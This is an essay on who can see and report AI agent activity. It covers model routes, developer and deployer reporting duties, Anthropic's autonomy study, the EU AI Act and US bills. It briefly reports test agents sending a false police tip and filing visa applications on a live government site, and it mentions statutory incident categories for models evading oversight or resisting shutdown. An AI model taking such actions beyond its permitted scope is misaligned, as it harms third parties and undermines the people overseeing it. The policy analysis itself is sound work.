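# Who can report what AI agents do: gaps left by open-weight models and third-party agent software

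## How an AI agent is assembled and what each party can see

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. It works in a loop. Software sends a language model the goal and the progress so far, the model returns text that names an action, and the software carries out the action and includes the result in the next request. One task may take a few rounds or several hundred.

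One organisation usually trains an agent's model, another writes the software around it, and others run the services the agent acts on. The firm that deploys the agent may have made none of these. So a regulator or researcher who wants to know what agents are doing across an economy first has to work out who can report it.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. This differs from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. They wanted to collect the information from agents already in use, because tests before release can't cover what customers do afterwards. Customers retrain a model, connect it to tools and wrap it in software that keeps it working towards a goal. Two copies of the same system can also behave quite differently under different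 prompts.

The paper's main analysis assumes that a company runs the agent, or at least its model, and serves it to users. Such a company can see the inputs and outputs. A shorter section covers agents that bypass any such company because the user has downloaded the parts or combined systems from several suppliers. Who should report depends heavily on whether these agents are still the exception.

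### The parts and the parties

A hypothetical wholesaler wants an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The agent should match invoices against orders, pay those that match, and write to the supplier about those that don't. The wholesaler hires a contractor as the agent builder, the party that combines a model and a scaffold into a working agent. The scaffold is the software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and turns its output into actions. The contractor downloads an open-source scaffold, whose developers do not know the wholesaler exists.

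The contractor then connects the scaffold to two models. The organisations that trained them are called model developers. One is a closed model, which outsiders can use only through services that its developer runs or licenses. The other is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The wholesaler runs the open-weight model on a server in its office. This is called self-hosting, because the wholesaler uses hardware that it owns or rents and no model service handles the requests.

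The wholesaler is the deployer, the party that puts the agent to use. The accounts clerk who starts the agent each morning is the user. The companies behind the email and payment services are tool providers. A host is a company that runs models on its own hardware for customers, whether or not it trained them. In this example, the closed model's developer is also its host. A router passes requests to many models and hosts through one interface, and the wholesaler does not need one yet.

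The clerk starts a session, which is the full chain of model requests and tool calls in the agent's work on one task. A tool call is a model's request to use an outside function. The scaffold sends 10 planning requests to the closed model and 40 requests, one per subtask, to the open-weight model. The models' replies contain 12 tool calls, 4 for payments from the closed model and 8 for emails from the open-weight model.

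The literature uses "deployer" for different parties. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use it for the intermediary who adapts a model to a purpose, which would be the contractor. They point out that the EU's AI Act uses it for the party that uses the system, which would be the wholesaler. For Chan and colleagues, a deployer operates a system and serves it to users, so the company that serves the closed model counts as one. A law that told "deployers" to report without defining the term could be read as applying to any of these three parties.

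The Act does not define an AI agent either. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply to it.

### Routes from an agent to a model

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, lists the ways an agent can reach a model. These routes differ in who handles the request.

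- The developer's own service. The request goes straight to the company that trained the model. The wholesaler's 10 planning requests travel this way.
- Resale through a cloud platform. The customer buys access from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and either the platform or the developer may handle the request. On Amazon's Bedrock service it is Amazon, and according to AWS's *Data retention* the content does not go to the model's developer. On Microsoft's Foundry the customer pays through an Azure account, but Microsoft states that Anthropic operates its Claude models there and processes the data.
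- A router. OpenRouter, the best-known example, receives the request and passes it on to a host, so two companies handle it.
- A host of open-weight models, such as Groq, Together AI or Fireworks AI. The host handles the request, and the developer of the model need not be involved.
- A relay. This is a go-between that forwards requests to some other service, sometimes under a web address that gives no hint of the model behind it. Cloudflare and Portkey run gateways of this sort for customers, and a firm can run its own with the LiteLLM software. The operator of the relay and the service at the far end both handle the request.
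- A local runtime, such as Ollama or LM Studio, which runs an open-weight model on the user's own machine. The request never leaves it. The wholesaler's 40 subtasks go this way.

The developer of a closed model can't always see how it is used, as the two cloud entries show. Anthropic handles the requests when a firm buys a Claude model from Microsoft, but doesn't receive their content when the firm buys it from Amazon. This is true even for the recent Claude Fable models, for which Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. Amazon keeps the prompts and replies for up to 30 days and carries out any review itself.

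A company that handles a request may not keep a copy of it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon retains nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the customer's settings, but when its automatic classifiers flag traffic for OpenAI's closed models, it keeps that traffic for up to 30 days. OpenRouter stores metadata for every request, such as response times and token counts (tokens are the units of text a model processes). By default it does not store the text, with exceptions for suspected child abuse material and for certain endpoints where it or the host may keep prompts to prevent abuse. According to OpenRouter's table of host policies, some hosts keep nothing after processing, some keep content only for safety purposes, and some keep it for a stated period.

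Canale and Soulis note that most agents let the user switch routes by changing one setting. The wholesaler could move its planning requests from the developer's service to Bedrock in a minute. The agent would work exactly as before, but the developer would no longer see the content of those requests.

An agent's brand name is little help in working out the route. Ollama states that it does not see prompts people run locally, but its program can also send requests to models in Ollama's cloud, and then the company acts as a host. The program can also start coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex and connect them to local models, as Real Python describes. If someone runs Claude Code this way, Anthropic wrote the scaffold, but a different organisation may have trained the model.

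### What each party sees

The table shows what each party can see of the wholesaler's session. The last row shows what would change if the planning requests went through a router or through a cloud platform that handles them itself.

| Party | What it sees | What it could record | What it cannot know | Did a human approve the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the closed model | 10 planning requests and the replies, including 4 payment orders | Text, time, customer account | The 40 subtasks, beyond what the scaffold quotes from them; the 8 emails; whether the payments went through | Knows only if a later request mentions it |
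| Developer of the open-weight model | Nothing after the download | Downloads from its own site | That the wholesaler's agent exists | Cannot know |
| Scaffold authors | Nothing after the download, unless their software reports back | Downloads | Which models, tools and tasks the agent has | Cannot know |
| Agent builder (contractor) | The design; the running agent only if the wholesaler grants access | Models, tools and permissions as built | What the agent did this morning, without access to logs | Knows whether the agent asks, but not what the clerk answered |
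| Deployer (wholesaler) | All 50 model requests and all 12 tool calls | The whole session | What happens inside the closed model or the outside services | Knows, if the scaffold logs the answer |
| Email service | 8 emails | Sender, recipient, text, time | The payments, the models, the goal; perhaps that an agent was involved | Cannot know |
| Payment service | 4 payments | Payee, amount, account, time | The emails, the models, the reasons for paying | Has only the application's word |
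| User (clerk) | What the screen shows | Instructions and approvals | Steps that the agent took without showing them | Knows about the clerk's own approvals |
| Router or cloud platform, if the wholesaler used one | The 10 planning requests | Metadata, and text where its terms allow | The same things as the closed model's developer | Knows only if a later request mentions it |

Only the wholesaler can see the whole session, and only if someone turned logging on. The closed model's developer sees four payment orders, but an order in a model's reply is only text until the scaffold acts on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot tell whether the trades its model orders for customers take place, or reliably link customers' separate requests into sessions.

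Tool providers see only part of what an agent does, by design. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Under MCP, each tool server receives only the context it needs. The full conversation stays with the application that runs the agent, and one server cannot see into another. This is sensible, since few firms would want their email service to read their payment instructions, but it also means that neither the email service nor the payment service can reconstruct everything the wholesaler's agent did that morning.

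The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol further reduced, slightly, what services can see. According to the release notes, it removed the protocol's own session identifier, so the protocol no longer links one call to the next. Each call includes the name and version of the client application, which need not reveal the model. A payment service that wants to link its 4 calls can still issue a reference for the model to pass back with each one, but that reference won't link the payments to the 8 emails unless someone also passes it to the email service.

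A tool's developer may know even less about how agents use it than the operator of the service behind it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 publicly available MCP tools, published by companies such as Anthropic and Griffin Bank and by individual open-source programmers. Download counts were available for some of them, but the data did not show whether agents then called the tools. Like the scaffold's authors, the author of a downloadable payment connector may not see how agents use it after download.

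Human approval is the hardest fact for outsiders to establish. Under the tool specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol doesn't prescribe how to ask, so that is left to the application. A payment service can send a question back during a call, for instance to confirm a large transfer, but the answer comes through the wholesaler's own software, and the service has to trust that a person gave it.

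Reed and colleagues come to a similar view of AI supply chains in general, though they consider who knows about risks, while the table covers who can see activity. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how the models are used, while users know the uses but may not know the weaknesses. No single actor has the complete picture, partly because commercial confidentiality keeps knowledge from being passed down the chain and partly because some risks appear only when the components are combined. Even with a complete log of its agent's actions on its own server, the wholesaler might not recognise a failure that the model's developer had seen many times.

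The closed model's developer misses 40 of the session's 50 model requests (80 percent) and the 8 emails among its 12 tool calls (two thirds). It misses none of the money, because every payment order appeared in its model's replies. The unobserved share is the fraction of agent activity that the parties under a given reporting duty cannot see. Calculating it requires specifying both the duty and the unit of measurement.

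### Why counting requests does not measure autonomy

Autonomy, the degree to which an agent works without human direction or approval, is a property of a particular deployment, so the number of model requests is not a good measure of it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, since developers can choose how independently an agent works without changing its capabilities or environment. The paper defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Stein likewise ties autonomy to how someone has configured the system, and separates it from the agent's tools, which determine what actions are possible. Claude Code, for example, can ask permission for its actions or run in a mode that doesn't ask. Anthropic also treats autonomy as emerging from the model, the user and the product together.

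Suppose a second wholesaler installs the same agent but requires a manager to release every payment in the bank's own software. The counts are still 10, 40 and 12, and the closed model developer cannot tell from its records which of the two firms has a person check every payment.

The count can even rise when supervision increases. If the manager's objections go back to the model as corrections, each one sets off another round of requests, so a closely supervised agent can make more requests than an unsupervised one. The count also falls if the firm switches to a more capable model that needs fewer attempts, even if the firm has meanwhile stopped checking anything. A useful measure would need to include which actions a person approved, or how long the agent ran before anyone stepped in. If this information exists at all, it is with the deployer and in the scaffold's logs.

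### Three kinds of gap

People who say that some agent activity is "invisible" may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

The gap may refer to activity missed by a developer-only duty, a rule that requires activity reports from model developers and no one else. Such a duty, applied to the closed model's developer, would miss the wholesaler's 40 subtasks and 8 emails. The gap includes activity by open-weight models, closed models from developers that the law exempts or cannot reach, and closed models on cloud platforms that do not share the content with the developer. Much of this activity passes through some company's systems, so lawmakers could shrink the gap by extending the duty to hosts, routers, cloud platforms or tool providers.

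A narrower gap consists of activity outside every commercial intermediary, counting all of those companies as intermediaries. The 8 emails are not in this gap because the email service handled them, even though the model that wrote them ran in the wholesaler's office. The 40 subtasks are in it, but would not be if the wholesaler had rented the open-weight model from a host. The entire session would be in the gap if the agent had used only the open-weight model and done nothing except sort files on the office server. If that server were rented, the company that owns it would know that a machine was busy, and perhaps little else. Only the deployer or the user can report what happened.

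A third category, activity that no one records, overlaps with the other two. The office server may hold a complete log of the 40 subtasks even though no intermediary can see them, while the 10 planning requests could go unrecorded. Microsoft offers an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps neither prompts nor replies once a call is complete. If the wholesaler bought the model that way and left its scaffold's logging off, nobody would have the text of those requests an hour later, even though a large company had processed it. An approval that the clerk gives by nodding to a colleague also leaves no record. A duty to report such activity is useful only if someone also has a duty to record it.

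## The case for making model developers report

Many existing reporting rules and proposals apply only to model developers, even though a developer may see only part of what an agent does. In the wholesaler's session, the developer of the closed model saw 10 of the 50 requests. The reasons for making developers report are mostly practical, and none of them requires developers to see everything.

Developers are few and easy to find. In 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, reviewed the public reporting of 13 organisations. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists them: Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. A full list would be somewhat longer. It would include xAI and Midjourney, for instance, which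 both appear in the ranking that Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes. But it would still be short enough that a regulator could meet with every developer on it. By contrast, Anthropic alone has thousands of customers who build on its API, the interface through which their software sends requests to its models, and no regulator has a list of those customers.

A developer that runs its own model also already has the data, because it can't answer a request without processing the text. Partnership on AI gave this kind of reason for concentrating on model providers in its first progress report, in 2025. Developers can also apply the same definitions to every customer's traffic. If a regulator instead asked a thousand deployers what fraction of their agents' actions a person had approved, they would answer using different definitions of approval.

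Nor do its employees have to read anyone's conversations to do this. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), providers that host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. (The words "that host their own services" turn out to matter a good deal.)

Finally, governments already direct most of their demands about advanced AI at developers. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a California law requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to disclose how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone make a bioweapon. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. The article notes that, as of September 2026, no general federal rule required companies to disclose dangerous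 model behaviour. In October, a new White House task force told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents, including tamper-resistant logs.

Companies under this sort of pressure already have staff who write such reports, and officials already expect them, so a duty to report agent activity would add to existing work. It would still be a new duty, because the California law covers risk assessments and the federal measures cover incidents. Neither would show how many agents are running or how closely people supervise them.

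### The precedent of social media

The idea that developers should publish regular reports on their models' use comes from social media transparency reports. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to 2010, when Google first published how many requests it received from governments to remove content or hand over information. The number of companies publishing such reports rose from six in 2012 to more than 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021. After that, new voluntary reporting from the major platforms declined steeply, and X stopped updating its transparency page.

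The reports had a more basic weakness than their decline. Each platform chose what to count and how, so nobody could compare two platforms or add their figures together. Outsiders also rarely had enough access to check the numbers.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed six principles for reports on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Three principles keep what worked in social media reporting: put the information in one place, structure it clearly, and explain the context. The other three are meant to correct its weaknesses. Someone other than the company should decide what goes into the report, every company should report the same items in the same form, and each should explain how it calculated its statistics. The paper used 100 indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index as the items to report. Ten major developers had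 averaged 37 out of 100 on that index in 2023.

Europe's Digital Services Act shows how mandatory reporting can add to what the public knows. Nineteen platforms filed in the first round of reports. X's report showed that it had more than 2,000 content moderators working in English, but at most two whose primary language was Dutch, and at most two for Polish or Italian.

Foundation model developers have had no comparable obligation to publish, and their record is uneven. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 to 40, and the use and impact of models after release were among the most opaque areas. Stanford HAI considers the areas that have stayed opaque for three years good candidates for policy intervention. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) attributes the score gap between the 9 American companies and the 4 others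 to the part of the index that includes disclosure of usage data. A national law might therefore have the least power over the developers who disclose the least about use.

Partnership on AI is more positive about usage reporting. Tanjaya and Pratt's 2025 report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, set out four practices for developers: share usage information, support research on social impact, report incidents and policy violations, and share user feedback. For the 2026 review, they examined more than 150 documents from or about the 13 providers. They rated the leading companies' progress "significant" on usage information, the highest rating in the review, but only "moderate" on the other three practices. The rest of the field's progress on usage reporting is less clear, because it is rated "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. The review also found that practical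 obstacles with open models reduce reporting.

Readers can learn little about agents from these ratings. Tanjaya and Pratt's examples of usage information include the total time people spend chatting, use by country and sector, and information on downstream applications, but not the number of actions that a human approved. A developer could therefore earn a good rating on usage information without publishing anything about autonomy.

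### What one developer measured

The best evidence that a developer can report on agents is a study Anthropic published in February 2026. It uses two data sources because neither was enough alone. The public API data covers thousands of customers in many lines of business, but Anthropic sees their agents' actions only as separate tool calls. Anthropic can see whole sessions in Claude Code because it wrote the scaffold as well as the model, but Claude Code is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software.

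Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped, whether because it had finished, had a question or had been interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic guesses that it fell because new users changed the mix, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

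The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability wasn't the only cause, and that users were learning to trust the agent with longer jobs. That's plausible, though run length is a rough measure of autonomy, as Anthropic concedes, because a faster model finishes the same unsupervised job sooner. The figure does show an advantage of scale. Seeing what happens to one run in a thousand takes a very large collection of records, and a firm with a few hundred runs of its own would have noticed nothing, because nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

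Claude Code users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of runs against 5 percent for new users. They seem to stop approving each step and watch for trouble. Anthropic concludes that the law should not require a human to approve every action. It sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a regulator who counted only approvals would have missed the interruptions.

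Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude read each one with the surrounding conversation. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Claude also judged whether each call came from an agent with some safeguard, whether a human was involved, and whether the action could be undone.

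- 80 percent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way.
- 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. Humans had some involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Some groups of calls combined low risk with high autonomy. Automated cryptocurrency trading, for example, averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The group with the highest risk score, 6.0, consisted of requests to hide code that steals access keys inside ordinary-looking software features.

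Claude was grading tool calls that Claude had made. Anthropic's privacy rules kept its staff from reading customers' data to check the grades, so they tested the method on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported a human who wasn't there, so the 73 percent figure probably overstates how often a human took part. Anthropic considers the risk and autonomy scores useful for comparing kinds of action but advises against reading much into any single score.

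### Later reports, and who controls them

Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026, to examine whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through technical work. The API sample, the part that covers other companies' agents, dates from late 2025 and early 2026.

Other developers have mostly reported on adoption. OpenAI found that the heaviest business users send six times as many prompts as the median firm. Tom's Hardware's *Research commissioned by OpenAI and Anthropic claims that workers are more efficient* objects that this shows only that some companies use ChatGPT more than others. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that programmers worldwide sent 78 percent more batches of code changes online than a year earlier. Neither figure shows whether a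 person was checking the AI's work. The closest counterpart to Anthropic's run lengths seems to be in *AI Agent Autonomy* by Jellyfish Research, whose company trains no frontier model. It uses Claude Code records from firms that buy Jellyfish's analytics software.

Voluntary reports also let the company choose the questions. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of such data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Anthropic has partly addressed this complaint. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, it let outside researchers study their own questions using a large set of real conversations. But Anthropic kept the raw data, ran the analyses itself and reviewed every result before release.

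Supporters of a legal duty to report can point to Anthropic's study, which shows that the work is feasible, and to the scarcity of similar studies, which suggests that the industry as a whole won't produce them voluntarily. A law could set the questions in advance, as Bommasani and colleagues wanted, and give an auditor access to the method.

### What the developer could not see

A law could not so easily fix the limits Anthropic lists in its own study. The data come from a single provider, and agents on other models may behave differently. Without reliable links between API requests, Anthropic can't tell whether a hundred tool calls came from one long-running agent or a hundred short ones. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit the same file.

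Human review outside the conversation also distorts the figures. The second wholesaler's manager approves its payment orders at the bank, so they would probably be recorded as actions with no human involved. The 73 percent may therefore be too low if it is meant to cover all human oversight and not only what appears in the conversation. The two errors affect the figure in opposite directions, and nobody knows the size of either.

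Tests can look like real use. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security evaluations. The confusion is worst in the riskiest groups, which a regulator would look at first.

To protect privacy, Anthropic's system also drops any group with too few calls or too few customers, so if three customers used Claude for something new and dangerous, the study would not show it. Developers might be able to report such rare cases confidentially to a regulator, but those customers would lose some of the privacy that is an argument for having developers report.

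A developer can also hold a record without noticing what is in it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, Hoefer reports. Between May and August another model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. Anthropic was running these agents itself, so it was the deployer as well as the developer and had far better access to them than to a customer's agent.

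### Models sold through the cloud

The argument so far assumes that the developer receives the text of each request. It doesn't when a customer buys a Claude model through Amazon's Bedrock service. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Google Cloud as another sales channel.

Suppose the wholesaler's closed model were a Claude model and the wholesaler moved its 10 planning requests to Bedrock. If only developers had to report, the unobserved share would rise from 80 percent to 100 percent of model requests, and from two thirds to 100 percent of tool calls.

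Model developers would still have some information about use through cloud providers. Futurum Group reports that Anthropic counts the full amount billed through its cloud partners as its own revenue, including the partners' share, so it must know roughly how much customers spend there. Spending is a crude measure of how much customers use the models, but it doesn't show what the agents did or who approved it.

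Anthropic's study says its sample came from "our public API" and doesn't mention cloud resale. Readers can't tell whether it includes any calls made through Microsoft, and calls made through Amazon are presumably absent. The missing customers may well differ from those in the sample, since large companies often find it easier to buy through a cloud account their lawyers have already approved.

Contracts that forbid storage, like the one Microsoft offers for Claude models, prevent Anthropic from sampling the calls later. In principle, a developer could classify each call while handling it, add it to a tally and discard the text. Amazon's automatic abuse classifiers already screen some traffic this way. Whether a no-storage contract permits such counting would depend on its wording, and a reporting law would have to settle the question. Cost might also be an obstacle, because a second model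 would have to read the traffic, but a small random sample would be enough for most statistics.

### A bill that puts the duty on developers

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce set thresholds within 180 days and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A designated developer would have seven days to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something on the bill's list has happened, so the duty to report would be limited by what the developer can see.

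The list includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, the theft of its parameters, and capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It also includes near misses, where only luck or someone outside the company prevented the harm. Behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it is exempt, unless it indicates how the model would behave in real use. Fines could reach $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence.

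PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) quotes Moran as wanting the government to have "the information needed to act quickly" when a powerful system goes wrong. To encourage candour, the bill would exempt developers' reports from freedom-of-information requests and keep them out of lawsuits against the developer. Hoefer explains that companies might want this because a frank account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. But the public would not see the reports. Partnership on AI similarly complains that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour confidential disclosure.

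The duty to report would fall on whoever trains a designated model, and on anyone who modifies one so substantially that the result meets the threshold. The wholesaler's contractor, who only connects models to a scaffold, would not have to report, and neither would the wholesaler or a host that runs the model unchanged.

As a source of information about agents, the bill has two weaknesses. First, it covers only incidents and capabilities, so a million uneventful sessions would produce no report. Developers would not have to report how many agents their models had run, so readers could not tell whether ten incidents was a high or low rate. Second, the duty to report depends on what the developer knows, and the bill contains no express duty to monitor customers' use. A developer that sells through Bedrock, or keeps no text from customers' sessions, would have less to report because it saw less.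 The Secretary could perhaps narrow this gap by regulation.

Congress has not moved quickly on such bills. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Is partial data good enough?

Supporters of requiring developers to report can accept these limits and still argue that partial data are better than none. In February 2026, Anthropic published its first figure for how often a human was involved when its customers' agents used a tool. The figure is flawed, but the company already had the records needed to produce it. Waiting for a scheme that covers every host, builder and deployer could mean years without any figures while agents spread into medicine and finance. Regulators could also use developers' reports to decide where to ask deployers for more data.

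Counts from one developer are useful for some purposes. They set a minimum for the whole economy, so if a developer could establish that its models had carried out 8,000 irreversible actions without human approval, the total would be at least 8,000. Trends in these counts can also be useful, provided the coverage stays the same. If many customers moved from Anthropic's API to Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic's counts would fall even if the number of agents didn't change.

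Percentages are much less robust. Anthropic writes that humans are "usually in the loop", which is a fair summary of its sample but could easily be mistaken for a fact about all agents. Suppose a developer sees a fraction *v* of all tool calls, and a fraction *p* of the calls it sees have no human involved. Since a human might be involved in all of the unseen calls or none of them, the fraction of all calls with no human involved lies between *vp* and *vp* + (1 − *v*).

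If *p* is 27 percent, the remainder of Anthropic's 73, and we ignore classification errors, a developer that saw 90 percent of all tool calls could place the true figure between about 24 and 34 percent, which is precise enough to be useful. A developer that saw half could place it only between about 14 and 64 percent. No developer can work out *v* from its own records.

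## The case for making agent builders and deployers report

The wholesaler does not have this problem with its own agent, because its *v* is 1 when logging is turned on. Its *v* would still be 1 if the contractor replaced the closed model with an open-weight one, although the closed model's developer would then no longer see any of the agent's activity.

Agent builders and deployers also make the decisions that a report on autonomy would describe. The contractor connected the agent to the payment service and set its permissions, and the wholesaler decided which steps the clerk has to approve. A model developer can only infer these choices from the traffic it handles. It would probably miss the approvals that the second wholesaler's manager gives at the bank, while that wholesaler could just report the rule that requires them.

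*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats AI agents as a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of delegating work to someone whose conduct you can't fully observe. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will work on agents that act at great speed and scale. But principals who can't follow everything an agent does should still know what authority they gave it, and a report on designed autonomy requires little other information.

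Deployers are also easier to regulate than some developers. A European or American regulator may have little power over DeepSeek or Alibaba, but the wholesaler has premises and a tax number in the country where its agent pays people.

### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act already places some duties on agent builders and deployers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on someone else's general-purpose model, the Act regulates both the model and the system around it. The model's provider is responsible for the model, while the system's provider and the deployer have separate duties for the system.

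The AI Act defines providers and deployers broadly. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist whose agent manages a private share portfolio is not a deployer.

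The contractor is the provider of the invoice agent if it supplies the agent under its own name. But putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a wholesaler that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name may be both provider and deployer. A small firm that hires a freelancer to build an agent could become its provider without realizing it.

These are the Act's main duties to log activity and report incidents:

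| Role | Logs | Incidents | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | No duty to log customers' sessions | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Build in automatic logging (Article 12); keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19) | Report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days (Article 73) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
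| Deployer of a high-risk system | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) | Tell the provider and the authority immediately (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Provider or deployer of any other agent | None | None | – |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The December 2027 date, 16 months later than the original, is for systems used in the sensitive areas that Annex III lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The August 2028 date is for systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them. The amendments don't seem to have postponed Article 73 itself, but it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until the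 later dates.

The rules do not apply to an agent already in use on the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

Many agents are not "high-risk" under the Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that an agent is not necessarily one. Nannini and colleagues, who classify common agents by what they do, count a recruitment agent that ranks candidates as high-risk. An agent that checks invoices against orders and triggers payments is not high-risk unless it also assesses someone's creditworthiness, so the wholesaler would have no duty under the Act to log anything. Coding agents are generally not high-risk either, although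 software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

Some obligations still apply to agents outside the high-risk class. According to the European Commission, transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. These rules are meant to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, but they don't give regulators a count of agents.

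Under Article 21 an authority can demand a provider's logs by giving a reason, but even for a high-risk agent, the Act doesn't oblige anyone to count the sessions in them, add up the irreversible actions or publish a total. Incident reports wouldn't supply the total either, because an agent that works without supervision and harms nobody doesn't generate one. They cover only serious incidents, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property, or a breach of the law protecting fundamental rights.

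The logs may also omit the most important fact here, which is whether a person approved what the agent did. Article 12 requires logs to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, which leaves the designer considerable discretion. It expressly requires the log to identify the people who checked the result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A recruitment agent's log might therefore satisfy the Act without showing whether a recruiter approved each rejection.

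Divided supervision would also make it harder for an authority to compile totals. Under the July amendments, the AI Office generally supervises agents whose model and system come from the same company or group. National authorities remain responsible for the rest, including most deployers. An agent that OpenAI sells and a contractor's agent built on the same OpenAI model could therefore have different supervisors.

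Still, the Act's logging rules provide much of what is needed to produce statistics. A firm with six months of consistently formatted logs can use a database query to count the sessions in which nobody approved an action. Lawmakers would need to add a common definition of approval and require firms to report the count. They would also need to extend the logging rules to ordinary business agents, which would be the expensive part.

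### Two American proposals

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes a framework for "custodial user agents", software that a person expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. A platform is large if it has had at least 50 million American customers or subscribers in any of the previous 12 months. The draft mainly aims to promote competition by stopping these platforms from shutting out other companies' agents.

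In return for access, agents and the companies that offer them would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), keep real-time records of what each agent did and make those records available to the user. The FTC's registry would track which agents people had designated, evaluate agents and list trusted providers. None of this depends on the model, so an agent would have the same duties whether it ran on a self-hosted open-weight model or on GPT or Claude.

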